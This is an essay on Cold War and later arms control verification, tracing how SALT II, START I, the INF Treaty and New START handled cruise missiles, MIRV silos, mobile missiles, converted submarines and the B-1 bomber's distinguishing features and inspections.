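START I was much stricter about existing missiles than SALT II had been about existing bombers, because no visible difference could exempt an old missile. That was sensible, since a conventional AGM-86 looked so much like a nuclear one that any mark on it would have shown only what its owner claimed about the warhead.

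START I defined an ALCM as a type tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 1986. The United States chose that year because it had already tested the Tomahawk from an aircraft and did not want a naval missile to count as air-launched. The European Leadership Network (2021) found that cruise missiles were still hard to define in general terms because dozens of systems combined so many different components, and it considered this a problem for future agreements.

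### Proposals for checking missiles at sea

Sea-launched cruise missiles nearly prevented START I. At the December 1987 meeting, the Soviets proposed limiting each side to 400 of them, separate from the ceiling of 6,000 warheads. Only two classes of submarine and an agreed number of classes of surface ship would carry them, and inspectors could visit ships, naval bases, storage sites and factories. Howe doubted that either side could verify such limits, because shielding could defeat the inspectors' instruments. Akhromeyev replied that there would be no treaty without limits on these missiles. He later asked why inspectors could examine an army division but not a ship, and whether the reason was naval "egoism".

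OTA described how inspectors might verify a treaty that banned nuclear sea-launched missiles but allowed conventional ones. Each missile would first go to a facility on shore, where inspectors would confirm that it was not nuclear. They would then attach a tag, an identifying mark that nobody can copy, or wrap the missile's container in a seal that shows tampering, such as a net of optical fibres. Inspectors would later go aboard ships to check that every missile had a valid tag or seal.

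Unlike paint or a fairing, a tag of this kind is very hard to fake. But it is invisible from orbit, and it certifies only the missiles that the owner presents. OTA reported that by 1991 only one type, a coating of reflective particles known as "glitter paint", had completed development and testing against deliberate attack. Seals for missile containers were still at an early stage. START negotiators had considered tags and seals for mobile ballistic missiles and rejected them.

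The other main proposal was to detect the warhead's radiation. Every nuclear weapon contains several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which give off gamma rays and neutrons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sponsored a test aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, where scientists easily detected a nuclear cruise missile with a gamma-ray spectrometer. They concluded that they could have detected it through the launch tube from four or five metres away.

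This result showed that an inspector can find an unshielded warhead whose position is known, which OTA said few experts had doubted, but not that inspectors could find one a crew was hiding. A ship's steel decks absorb gamma rays, and a designer could reduce the signal by using only highly enriched uranium. A crew might also keep nuclear parts below deck and install them after the inspectors had left, although American missiles did not allow this. Shielding inside the missile was less of a worry because it would probably make the missile too heavy to fly.

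More powerful methods send radiation through the missile and measure how much comes out. OTA thought gamma-ray images made this way could show whether an existing type of missile contained nuclear material, but were better suited to a facility on shore than to a ship. The images could also reveal a warhead's design. Even the simpler *Slava* measurements had revealed something about the warhead's composition and design. Such disclosures would matter less under a complete ban, because neither side would have a legal warhead to protect.

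The US Navy refused to confirm or deny which ships carried nuclear weapons. It also feared that inspectors would learn about a ship's weak points, its mix of weapons and, on submarines, its methods of staying quiet. Supporters of limits replied that the United States had already accepted intrusive inspections under START and that inspectors could work under agreed restrictions.

OTA itself judged that inspections could keep track of the missiles that ships carried from day to day, but could not reveal a secret stockpile or a small number of illegal deployments. Factories for these missiles could look like any other light industry, and a cheater could move any stage of production elsewhere. I think this objection was stronger than the Navy's, because better instruments or tighter rules for inspectors would not have answered it.

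### Counting the carrier, banning the missile or accepting a declaration

Marking a casing is of little use when the limited capability is inside and the casing looks the same with or without it, as may be true of AI chips. For air-launched missiles, the negotiators put the visible difference on the bomber instead, and the B-1 later needed features to show that it could not carry them.

This worked much less well at sea. Lempert (1989), in *Cruise Missile Arms Control*, argued that the main obstacle was the many other jobs of the ships and submarines that carried the missiles, rather than the resemblance between nuclear and conventional missiles. The United States planned to equip about 190 ships and submarines for the Tomahawk. Satellites could count these vessels, but their launchers also fired anti-aircraft missiles or torpedoes, and usually only a very small fraction of a ship's cruise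 missiles were nuclear. A limit on launchers low enough to restrict nuclear missiles would also have restricted the Navy's conventional weapons.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, both nuclear and conventional, and agreed to eliminate their existing missiles and launchers. Factories for these missiles were as easy to hide as those for naval missiles, but analysts no longer had to determine which type of warhead a missile carried, because any ground-launched missile in that range was illegal. In exchange for the ban, the United States gave up the option of conventional ground-launched missiles in that range. It would not give up conventional missiles at sea, where the Tomahawk had become essential.

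The remaining option was to rely on declarations. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce each year how many nuclear sea-launched missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres they planned to deploy, up to 880 each, which was more than the United States intended to deploy. These announcements were politically binding but not part of START I, and there were no special arrangements for checking them. Some American analysts thought the agreement merely covered up a disagreement that could have prevented the treaty, while others valued it for making the Soviet programme less secret.

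In September 1991, after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered all nuclear cruise missiles off American ships and submarines, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced a matching withdrawal eight days later. For years the United States had refused limits on these missiles, saying it could not verify them. It now accepted a limit of zero, although the missiles were no easier to see and it had no new means of verification. Bush evidently thought that Soviet cheating would matter less. The withdrawal was easy to reverse, since both sides planned to keep missiles in storage and a ship in port could reload them within hours.

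## Missile silos and submarines that had to look different

Ballistic missile launchers were easier to limit than the tubes that fired cruise missiles, because a silo or a submarine's ballistic missile tube usually had only one use. But SALT II's MIRV ceilings depended on which missile a launcher held, and a satellite image of a closed silo shows little more than the lid and the equipment around it. The type rule helped only if analysts could tell one type of launcher from another.

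### The rule for new launchers

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* required launchers of missiles with MIRVs to be distinguishable from launchers of other missiles by "externally observable design features". The rule applied when a country built or converted a launcher after the treaty entered into force, or significantly changed its "principal observable structural design features". Submarines had to meet the same test, but the difference could be anywhere on their exterior.

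This was close to the weaker standard that SALT II applied to existing heavy bombers. A new shape of silo door would have been enough, even if the silo could hold either kind of missile. But under the type rule, if a country put a missile with MIRVs into a silo marked for single-warhead missiles and the other side found out, every silo of that type would count toward the MIRV ceilings.

The rule would have affected few silos. SALT II prohibited both countries from starting additional fixed ICBM launchers, so the rule could apply only to conversions and major rebuilding, and it exempted programmes that were under way at signature. This exemption covered the silos most likely to cause confusion, because the Soviet Union was already replacing older missiles with new ones that carried MIRVs.

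Soviet submarines were easier to tell apart. According to the official data in Federation of American Scientists (1979), 144 of the 950 Soviet submarine launchers were for missiles with MIRVs, enough for nine 16-tube submarines of the class NATO called Delta III. The Delta III carried a longer missile than the earlier Delta II, so the casing over its missile tubes stood higher above the hull. Satellites could see the extra height, which was tied to capability because the longer missile needed it.

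### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The hardest case for silos was in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. According to a declassified American intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, the fields had 120 launchers in October 1972, possibly intended for European targets. The launchers held the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs.

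By 1976 the two fields had 180 launchers, all of which looked like launchers for the SS-19, a newer missile that could carry six independently targetable warheads. Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the problem to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that autumn in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. He wrote that American intelligence indicated that some of the silos held SS-11s and others SS-19s, but had "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet Union had put the older missile into the newer missile's type of silo, so the launcher's shape no longer showed which missile was inside.

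Soviet negotiators in Geneva had just agreed to count every launcher of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 toward the ceiling of 1,320, but they wanted an exception for these two fields. They told the Americans that more silos there held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé welcomed the offer as a major step, partly because it was the first sign that the mixing was confined to two fields. But the Soviet claim about the silos could not settle the matter because American analysts had no way to check it.

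A year later the Soviet Union gave up the exception. President Carter had argued that the ceiling of 820 on ICBM launchers with MIRVs must include all the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, since it was hard to be certain which ones held such missiles. A U.S. State Department memorandum records Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's reply in Washington in September 1977. He called the problem "artificially contrived" and said that American satellites could recognise MIRV launchers by specific visible features. He agreed to count all the silos anyway, and described the decision as painful.

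The memorandum does not record Gromyko naming any of these features. If they existed, he could have strengthened his case by describing them, and the Soviet Union could have kept the silos with SS-11s out of the count. But he had other reasons to settle. He linked the concession to Carter's assurance that the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on as many of its heavy missiles as it liked within the limit of 820, and he wanted to finish the treaty quickly.

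The same meeting exposed a weakness in relying on flight tests to identify missiles with MIRVs. Carter wanted to ban tests of all new ICBMs, because a country could test a new missile with one warhead and later install a MIRV system it had already proved on another missile. Gromyko objected that both countries could tell single-warhead missiles from MIRVed ones during tests, and asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" This did not answer Carter's concern, because an observer could correctly identify the payload in every test and still not know what the owner would install later.

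SALT II included "all ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas" in the MIRV ceilings. According to the Soviet account of 1976, at least 91 of the 180 silos in these two fields did not hold missiles with MIRVs, but all of them counted against the limit of 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs. The Soviet Union still had room under that limit. In June 1979 it declared 608 such launchers, which had to include the two fields, leaving 212 places free. The overcount would also shrink if the Soviet Union replaced the remaining SS-11s with SS-19s.

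American satellites alone had not determined which missiles were in the silos, but they could identify the two fields and count the launchers, which was all the treaty's solution required. Satellites can also photograph the evidence left when a silo is destroyed. *Reaping Wheat, Not War in Central Ukraine* (Kozaryn, 1996) reported that the American, Ukrainian and Russian defence ministers jointly blew up an SS-19 silo at Pervomaysk in January 1996.

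### The Soviet complaint about Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about American silos in November 1978, 14 months after Gromyko had dismissed the American complaint. Soviet negotiators asked how they could distinguish Minuteman II launchers, whose missiles had one warhead, from Minuteman III launchers, whose missiles had MIRVs. They added that American shelters over the silos made this harder. This account comes from a State Department report reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

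The US Air Force used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep bad weather out of silos during construction and modernisation. In 1973 it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. After Soviet protests under the 1972 agreement, the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977, but the Soviet Union replied that they still hindered its satellites.

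The United States maintained that it had never meant the shelters to conceal anything, but it stopped using them in May 1979 as part of resolving the dispute over the two types of Minuteman. Shortly afterward it signed SALT II, which banned such shelters. The United States had made a similar complaint in 1977, when the Soviet Union stretched a large net over a test silo during conversion. The Soviet Union denied that the 1972 agreement applied but later removed the net.

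The State Department report does not identify any permanent difference between the two kinds of Minuteman silo. Removing the shelters let Soviet analysts watch work on a silo and perhaps notice when a crew swapped one missile for another. This could help them update an existing record but not learn what had happened under earlier shelters, and the United States had finished deploying its Minuteman IIIs by the mid-1970s.

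The Soviet Union could have demanded that every Minuteman silo count as a MIRV launcher, the rule it had accepted for its own fields in Ukraine. That would have put the United States, with 450 Minuteman IIs and 550 Minuteman IIIs, 180 over the ceiling of 820. But the treaty counted only the 550 Minuteman IIIs. The Soviet Union presumably had enough other information to accept that figure, because its satellites had observed the Minuteman fields for years and the American programme was widely reported. If so, photographs taken over time could help distinguish the two types of launcher even when one photograph of a closed silo was not enough.

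### Why SALT II banned the SS-16

The negotiators did not try to agree on a visible difference for one Soviet missile, the SS-16. It was a road-mobile, three-stage ICBM that appeared to share several components with the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. The SS-20 essentially used the SS-16's first two stages. SALT II did not limit the SS-20, because the treaty covered only land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres.

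If the Soviet Union had deployed both missiles, it could have presented SS-16s as SS-20s, or kept SS-20s that it could later upgrade. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the two deployments would have been very difficult to tell apart, so the United States sought a ban on the SS-16. SALT II already prohibited converting launchers of shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers, but compliance would have been hard to check if a legal ICBM closely resembled the SS-20.

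A type rule would not have worked well either, because it would have made every SS-20 count as an ICBM, and the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s in large numbers to replace its older medium- and intermediate-range missiles. A distinctive mark on the launch vehicle would have identified the vehicle, but not the missile inside its closed canister. Giving up the SS-16 was a much smaller sacrifice for the Soviet Union, because it had not built a large force of them.

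The treaty therefore banned the production, testing and deployment of the SS-16. It also prohibited the Soviet Union from making the missile's third stage, its reentry vehicle and the device that aimed the reentry vehicle. These parts could have helped turn an SS-20 into an ICBM, although satellites were unlikely to see them being made in a factory. A separate protocol prohibited all mobile ICBM deployments, but the SS-16 ban still mattered because the protocol was due to expire at the end of 1981 and the treaty was to last through 1985.

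Flight tests made the ban easier to check. According to the State Department report to the Senate committee, the SS-20 could reach the Aleutian Islands and western Alaska from its likely bases, but not the 48 contiguous states. A lighter payload or another stage would extend its range, but the report expressed confidence that the United States would detect the intercontinental tests that such a modified missile needed. The Soviet Union had already tested the SS-16, however, so it might have been able to keep a few without further tests.

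This gap led to a dispute. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported seven alleged Soviet arms control violations to Congress. Pike and Rich (1984) reviewed five of the charges for the Federation of American Scientists, including one about the SS-16 mobile missile. The administration believed that the Soviet Union had probably deployed SS-16s at Plesetsk, a northern test range, but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. Under a ban, a single confirmed SS-16 would have proved a violation, but analysts still had to identify one, and the satellite evidence was inconclusive.

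### The SS-20 and SS-25 under the INF Treaty

The same problem returned in 1987 with the missiles' roles reversed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the SS-20 but let the Soviet Union keep a newer mobile ICBM, the SS-25. The two missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, and crews transported both in canisters, so a hidden SS-20 force might have passed for part of the legal SS-25 force.

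This time the Soviet Union would not give up the ICBM, which it was already deploying, but it accepted inspectors. The INF Treaty let the United States station a permanent team outside the factory at Votkinsk, where workers assembled SS-25s. The inspectors could measure and X-ray vehicles and canisters leaving the plant, and have up to eight canisters opened each year. Because they could check a missile before the Soviet Union sent it to its base, they did not need a visible difference between two closed canisters.

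The treaty also made satellites more useful at the bases. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the launcher shelters at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles into the open on their launch vehicles. This helped analysts count the launchers and notice any SS-20 vehicles, which had six axles instead of the SS-25's seven. But analysts could not see inside the canisters, so the type of vehicle did not prove which missile it carried.

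Some SS-25s moved into former SS-20 bases, and the two governments agreed on another check there. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister, because the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single one. This difference came from the weapon itself and was harder to fake than the number of axles, but inspectors could measure it only at close range. The measurements could also reveal something about the warhead, so the two sides restricted the equipment and how inspectors used it.

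Satellites alone could not have confirmed that every canister held an SS-25. The Soviet Union could keep the missile because it accepted foreign inspectors at the factory and the bases. Earlier Soviet governments would have regarded a foreign presence at a working missile plant as espionage. SALT II had no inspectors, so it had to ban the SS-16.

### Submarines and silos with new jobs

A launcher can also stop counting toward treaty limits if it is converted to another use or falls into disrepair. The United States had 177 old silos and other launchers for its Atlas and Titan I missiles, which it had deactivated by the end of 1966. The Soviet Union asked about them in 1975, apparently because it was unsure how quickly they could return to service. The United States supplied information to show that restoring them would be neither easy nor quick, and SALT II later excluded all 177 from its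 limits.

The two countries had already agreed, in their 1974 procedures for dismantling ICBM launchers, that reactivating a dismantled launcher should take substantially longer than building a new one. Satellites could check much of the dismantling. In early 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 launchers, and the United States could see that it would probably miss the deadline. Before American officials could complain, the Soviet Union admitted that 41 were not fully dismantled. It finished the work by June and held back new missile submarines from sea trials until then.

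For submarines, the Congressional Research Service (1982) listed similarly drastic methods. A country could destroy the submarine, cut out the section with the missile tubes and weld the hull back together, or remove some tubes and weld plates over the gaps. Each method leaves a change that is visible to satellites and expensive to reverse.

In the 2000s the US Navy made a less visible change to its four oldest Ohio-class submarines, which each had 24 tubes for Trident ballistic missiles. On each submarine, it fitted 22 tubes with canisters for seven conventional Tomahawk cruise missiles each, 154 in total, and turned the other two into chambers from which divers could leave the submarine. Because the tubes stayed in the hull, all 96 across the four submarines still counted as ballistic missile launchers under START I.

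New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, removed these four submarines from the count. Their 96 tubes would otherwise have taken up 12 percent of the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and heavy bombers. In one of the treaty's agreed statements, the United States promised to show Russian inspectors the submarines so they could confirm that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Inspectors could also check later that the Navy had not converted the tubes back.

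Satellites alone could not have distinguished the converted submarines from those that still carried Trident. Both had the same basic hull and rows of hatches, and used the same two home ports. Some converted submarines carried a large shelter for divers' vehicles on deck, but the Navy could remove it. The changes that affected what a converted submarine could fire were inside its tubes, where the Navy had installed canisters and removed launch equipment. Reversing the conversion would probably require a long stay in a shipyard, but much less time than building a new submarine, so the conversion would not have met the 1974 test for silos. The United States also had to let foreign inspectors examine a submarine full of conventional weapons, which the Navy had resisted when the START I negotiators discussed Tomahawks.

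New START also dealt with the five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that the United States had converted for missile-defence interceptors. These interceptors are large multistage rockets, and an observer may not be able to tell which rocket is inside a closed silo. The official American commentary on the treaty, available as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, describes two exhibitions required by the Seventh Agreed Statement. The first was to confirm that the United States had converted all five silos, and the second was to confirm that it had not converted them back.

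For all other launchers, New START prohibited the conversion. Neither country could put interceptors into ICBM or submarine missile launchers, or put ballistic missiles into interceptor launchers. Satellites might detect the construction work that such a conversion needed, and analysts would not have to decide whether the result was different enough. At Vandenberg, analysts could watch for new work or unfamiliar missiles, but could not confirm what was inside a closed silo. Two exhibitions were probably enough, since even converting all five silos back would have given the United States few extra ICBM launchers.

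New START relied much less than SALT II on how launchers looked from the outside. Like START I, it accepted differences that only inspectors could see. It also counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could visit a base and check the number on a selected missile. The treaty could therefore exempt weather shelters and the usual ways of covering equipment at ICBM bases from its ban on concealment. The commentary explains that banning these practices would have disrupted normal operations. The United States had accepted that disruption in 1979, when the Soviet Union could check only by satellite.

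## The B-1 bomber, from agreed features to conventional-only conversion

Under START I, hundreds of warheads in the American total depended on small details of the B-1 bomber, most of them visible only to an inspector. The treaty sorted heavy bombers by weapon or purpose. The U.S. Department of State's *Definitions Annex* separates bombers equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles from those equipped for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, and from those equipped only for non-nuclear weapons. Test and training aircraft had their own categories.

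The B-1 counted as one warhead when classed as a bomber with nuclear weapons other than ALCMs, however many bombs it could hold. It would normally have counted as ten if classed as an ALCM carrier. The Air Force had bought 100 B-1Bs, the production version, so the classification affected up to 900 of the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed each side.

### Why the B-1 needed its own agreement

The Air Force wanted the B-1 mainly to fly through Soviet air defences and drop bombs, but it was also designed to launch cruise missiles. The Air Force tested long-range nuclear ALCMs from two B-1s but never deployed the bomber with them. According to the official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation* (available from the Federation of American Scientists), no other existing type of bomber had been tested with these missiles but never deployed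 with them.

When only some bombers of a type carried ALCMs, START I normally had the owner list the characteristics of the ALCM version, then show inspectors how the categories differed by parking one bomber of each side by side. But the only B-1s that had ever carried ALCMs were test aircraft, which the treaty exempted from ordinary inspections and from the lists, so under the normal rules Soviet inspectors would have had nothing to compare a deployed B-1 with.

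The chief negotiators, Linton Brooks and Yuri Nazarkin, solved this on 31 July 1991, the day the treaty was signed, in one of seven exchanges of letters. The letters were legally binding but not part of the treaty. The two governments agreed on a list of features and accepted that any B-1 with those features belonged in the category of bombers that each counted as one warhead. The United States promised to exhibit the two test aircraft for comparison and to open every deployed B-1 to inspection between 45 and 165 days after the treaty entered into force.

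Another exchange covered the Soviet Tu-95RTs, a maritime patrol version of the Tupolev-95 bomber. SALT II had exempted the similar Tupolev-142 without listing its features. This time the Soviet Union listed the distinguishing features of its 37 Tu-95RTs. It also promised to supply photographs, exhibit one aircraft, and show the other 36 if the United States asked.

### The features and who could see them

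The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004) lists the features. A deployed B-1 had no large vertical blade antenna on top of its fuselage. Underneath, near the weapons bays, each side had five or seven joints for attaching pylons, the fittings that hold missiles outside an aircraft. The United States had to cover these joints by a "process equivalent to welding". One more joint on each side stayed open because mechanics used it to jack up the aircraft.

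The remaining features concerned the weapons bays. The B-1 had a movable bulkhead, or partition, between its forward and intermediate bays, and moving it forward made one bay long enough for cruise missiles. On deployed B-1s, the bulkhead had to stay in its factory position and all the bay doors had to be 4.56 metres long, so the AGM-86B missile, at about 6.3 metres, could not fit.

| Feature of a deployed B-1 | Satellite | Inspector outside | Inspector looking into the bay | Tied to carrying ALCMs? |
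|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large blade antenna | Perhaps | Yes | Not needed | Not clearly |
| Covered pylon joints | No, they are underneath | Yes, but not the bond under each cover | Not needed | Yes, for missiles outside the aircraft |
| Bay doors of 4.56 metres | No, they are underneath | Yes, with a tape measure | Not needed | Yes, as a sign of the bay's length |
| Bulkhead in its original position | No | Only by inference from the doors | Yes | Yes, for missiles inside the aircraft |

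Only the antenna was on top of the aircraft, and it was the weakest evidence. The agreed description does not connect it with launching missiles, so a government that secretly equipped a B-1 for ALCMs might have left it off. The bulkhead and the covered joints were much stronger evidence because they prevented a crew from loading the missiles, but no satellite could see them.

Satellites could still help detect a conversion in progress. In the letters, the United States agreed to keep several kinds of equipment away from B-1 bases, including ALCM pylons, the fixture for loading them, the rotary launchers that held ALCMs inside the aircraft, and any special equipment for moving the bulkhead. Without these items, a B-1 would have had to go to a major repair depot for conversion. According to the American commentary, the Soviet Union would easily notice if this happened on a large scale.

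In February 1991 an American official told the Soviet negotiators that converting one B-1 would take about 11.5 to 13.5 days, though this was only an estimate and the United States did not commit to it. If a depot could work on ten at a time, converting 100 aircraft would take about four months. Analysts would probably have noticed that many bombers passing through one depot, but they could easily have mistaken the conversion of three or four bombers for routine maintenance. The equipment ban was also hard to enforce for smaller items, because the letters did not let inspectors search smaller spaces than before.

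The B-1 had room for 22 ALCMs, 14 outside and eight inside, but START I prohibited the United States from equipping a bomber for more than 20. The Air Force had decided not to use two of the aircraft's sets of pylon joints and had no pylons for them. In one clause, the negotiators agreed to ignore these two sets as long as they stayed covered, so that a converted B-1 would count as equipped for no more than 20.

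### What START I kept inspectors from seeing

The list of features also limited what the United States had to reveal. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Inspections of Heavy Bombers, Former Heavy Bombers, Long-Range ALCMs* denied inspectors access to any part of a bomber's interior unrelated to the specified features or technical data. Inspectors could look into a B-1's weapons bay to find the bulkhead, but had no right to examine the cockpit or the electronics. The B-1 carried equipment for jamming enemy radar, and its designers had reshaped its engine inlets to reduce its radar reflection. Examining either closely could have helped Soviet engineers improve their air defences.

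The owner could hide even more by draping the aircraft, as long as inspectors could still see and measure the listed features. An escort chose where they could measure. For bombers on alert, no more than four inspectors could approach, for no more than 30 minutes, and they could measure only the closed bay doors. Escorts had to open the doors only if the bay was supposed to be large enough for an ALCM. On a B-1 with 4.56-metre doors, inspectors could therefore check the size of the bay without seeing what was in it.

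Inspectors could make some choices that the owner could not easily predict. The team leader chose which bombers to inspect, and those bombers could not leave the base until the team had finished. At each base, the leader could also have one pylon removed from one bomber of a type not supposed to carry ALCMs externally, exposing the joint behind it. In the weapons storage area, inspectors could select up to three containers or missiles large enough to be ALCMs. They first held a radiation detector against a container, and the escort had to open it only if the detector picked up radiation.

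These rules protected secrets well because both sides had agreed in advance what counted as evidence. But inspectors had no right to follow up a suspicion about anything not on the list. The procedure therefore depended on a good list, and the phrase "process equivalent to welding" turned out to be a weak point.

### The dispute over the joint covers

The treaty never defined the phrase. In December 1995, a year after START I entered into force, the United States told the treaty's joint commission that it had made all its deployed B-1Bs available for inspection, as the letters required, and that it considered the issue resolved (U.S. Department of State, *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative*, 1995).

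Five months later the United States announced that it would modify the covers on every operational B-1B. Engineers had found defects in how the covers were attached, and the Air Force considered the aircraft unsafe until these were fixed. The new covers would have a stronger bond and look slightly different, with no flexible sealant around the edges and an open drain hole in the circular covers. The United States expected to finish the fleet in about six months.

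The repair made the covers seem less permanent than the letters had implied. If mechanics could replace the covers on every B-1B within six months, they could also remove them. The United States had told the Soviet Union in 1991 that it would restore the joints only at a depot, but it now planned to do some of the work on the covers at ordinary bomber bases to save time. Although replacing a cover does not make a joint ready for a pylon, and the United States had announced the work, Russia had some reason to question the covers' value as evidence.

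The two sides settled the dispute in March 2004, nearly eight years after the announcement. In a statement coordinated with the other parties, the United States described the process. Mechanics took off the covers, applied metal epoxy to each cover and to the aircraft, and pressed the two together. They then added rivets to the oblong covers and bolts to the circular ones, and painted over the result. The parties agreed that these steps together were equivalent to welding.

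An inspector could not confirm most of this by looking. The statement acknowledged that inspectors would see only oblong and circular covers, and a painted cover with bolts but no epoxy might look much the same. The United States therefore agreed to brief inspectors at each base on how it had replaced the covers, and then let them examine every B-1 there. It would also identify any B-1s that were away and explain why, and inspectors could examine those on later visits. The Department of Defense text sets a timetable of up to 180 days. None of these visits counted against Russia's normal inspection quota.

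Russia could check the whole fleet rather than a sample, so it could at least confirm that no joint was open. The briefings explained what inspectors could not see, but Russia still had to trust the American account of the epoxy. The United States also promised to give notice of any future change to the covers, in advance unless flight safety prevented it. This promise addressed the problem of 1996 more directly than the chemistry of the epoxy did, because an unexplained change to an agreed feature can look like the start of a conversion.

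In a separate statement, the United States said it had no plans to return the B-1 to a nuclear role and would restore the joints only at a major repair facility. These assurances were easy to give because the B-1 had not had a nuclear mission for ten years.

### Removing the remaining nuclear equipment

The United States ended the B-1's nuclear mission in 1994, but START I continued to count the aircraft as a nuclear bomber because it still had its nuclear equipment. The physical conversion began in November 2007 and ended in March 2011, a month after New START replaced the expired START I. Air Force Global Strike Command's fact sheet *B-1B Lancer* describes two steps in the conversion.

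1. Workers welded a metal cylindrical sleeve into the rear attachment point of each set of pylon joints, so that the B-1's ALCM pylons could no longer fit.
2. They removed two cable connectors from each weapons bay. Only nuclear weapons used these connectors, and without them the signal that prepares a weapon for arming could not reach it.

Air Force officials interviewed for *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes, But the Bomber Will Still Get New Bombs* (Pawlyk, 2017) said that workers had cut bundles of wires out of the B-1's bays and that the Air Force had destroyed the pylons.

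The second step went further than the 1991 features, which had shown only that a B-1 could not carry ALCMs. A B-1 with covered joints and a short bay could still drop nuclear bombs, as START I allowed. Removing the connectors left it able to drop only conventional bombs. But this change was even harder to see than the covers. An inspector had to look inside the bay for a missing connector, and a converted B-1B would have looked the same in a satellite photograph as it had before.

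Reversing the conversion would have been feasible. Kenneth Vantiger, an arms control analyst at Global Strike Command, told Pawlyk that "anything is possible with money and time" when asked whether it was impossible. Richard Aboulafia, an aviation consultant, thought that restoring the nuclear equipment would be fairly cheap, but estimated that making the B-1 able to get through modern air defences would cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion. If so, the aircraft's declining military value was a stronger reason not to reverse the conversion than the welded sleeves.

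### How the whole type left the count

New START counted each deployed nuclear bomber as one delivery vehicle and one warhead. Counted this way, the 62 B-1Bs the Air Force had in 2017 would have used roughly 9 percent of the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty's First Agreed Statement, explained in the International Panel on Fissile Materials commentary, provided a way to remove them from the count.

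The United States first had to hold an exhibition, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, to show Russia how a converted B-1B differed from a nuclear one. The two sides recorded the differences, and every B-1B that already had them moved into the non-nuclear category, including those converted under START I. These aircraft no longer counted toward the treaty's limits, but they stayed in its database as long as any nuclear B-1B remained. After the last conversion, the treaty no longer covered the B-1B. The type was removed from the database, and its two bases, Ellsworth in South Dakota and Dyess in Texas, were no longer declared facilities.

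The rule worked like SALT II's type rule in reverse, because B-1Bs could leave the count only as a whole type, after the United States had converted every nuclear B-1B. This made verification simpler, because inspectors did not have to tell two groups of B-1Bs apart, and any B-1B with nuclear equipment would have been evidence of a violation. The B-52H was harder to verify because the Air Force wanted to keep some of them nuclear.

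Russia kept the right to send inspectors once a year to either Ellsworth or Dyess, where they could choose up to three B-1Bs and confirm that they still could not use nuclear weapons. Pawlyk reported that ten Russian officials came each year and alternated between the two bases.

Three aircraft is a small sample. If 31 B-1Bs were at the base and the United States had secretly restored nuclear equipment to five of them, inspectors choosing three at random would have only about a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. They would almost certainly discover a conversion of most of the fleet, however, and a conversion on that scale is what would have mattered to the military balance. Five extra bombers would have added less than 1 percent to the number of deployed missiles and bombers that the United States could legally have.

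### Using the pylons and the long bay again

The Air Force later began to restore the features it had given up in 1991, this time for conventional weapons. In August 2019, it showed at Edwards Air Force Base in California that it could still move the bulkhead. According to Casem's *Expanded carriage demonstration showcases possible B-1B capability*, this lengthened the intermediate bay from 180 inches (about 4.6 metres) to 269 inches (about 6.8 metres), enough to fit an AGM-86B. A test officer said the work took "a few work shifts" and was not permanent. The bulkhead had therefore been a weaker barrier than the 1991 estimate of about 12 days might suggest, since most of that time was presumably for restoring the joints.

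The Air Force next turned to the external joints, one of which already held a pylon for a targeting pod, which it had used for about 15 years. In November 2020 a B-1B flew with a conventional cruise missile on an external pylon, and two weeks later a B-1B released one in another test flight. Casem's *B-1B Lancer completes successful external release demonstration* explains that technicians adapted the targeting pod's pylon and replaced its wiring.

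The Air Force maintained that none of this would violate New START, because the B-1B would carry only conventional weapons. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, agreed. He told Pawlyk (2020), in *In First, Air Force Flies B-1 Bomber with Externally Mounted Stealthy Cruise Missile*, that the Air Force was partly reversing its earlier changes but not restoring the electronics that nuclear weapons required. This is a sound reading of New START, which limited nuclear bombers and did not restrict conventional missiles on converted ones. But it makes wiring, which satellites cannot see, the main evidence that the B-1B is non-nuclear.

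The demonstrations have since become a procurement programme. The Air Force requested $50.26 million for new pylons in its 2026 budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Funds New External Pylons for B-1*. It wants to raise the B-1B's load from 24 conventional cruise missiles to 36 by reopening six attachment stations, each originally meant for two nuclear ALCMs. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) announced in May that the pylon had passed its preliminary design review. D'Urso's *B-1B Bomber's New External Pylons Clear Critical Design Review* (2026) reported that it had passed the critical design review by 17 November, and Boeing can now prepare to build and test the hardware. Boeing also released a picture of a B-1B carrying a large hypersonic missile on one of the pylons.

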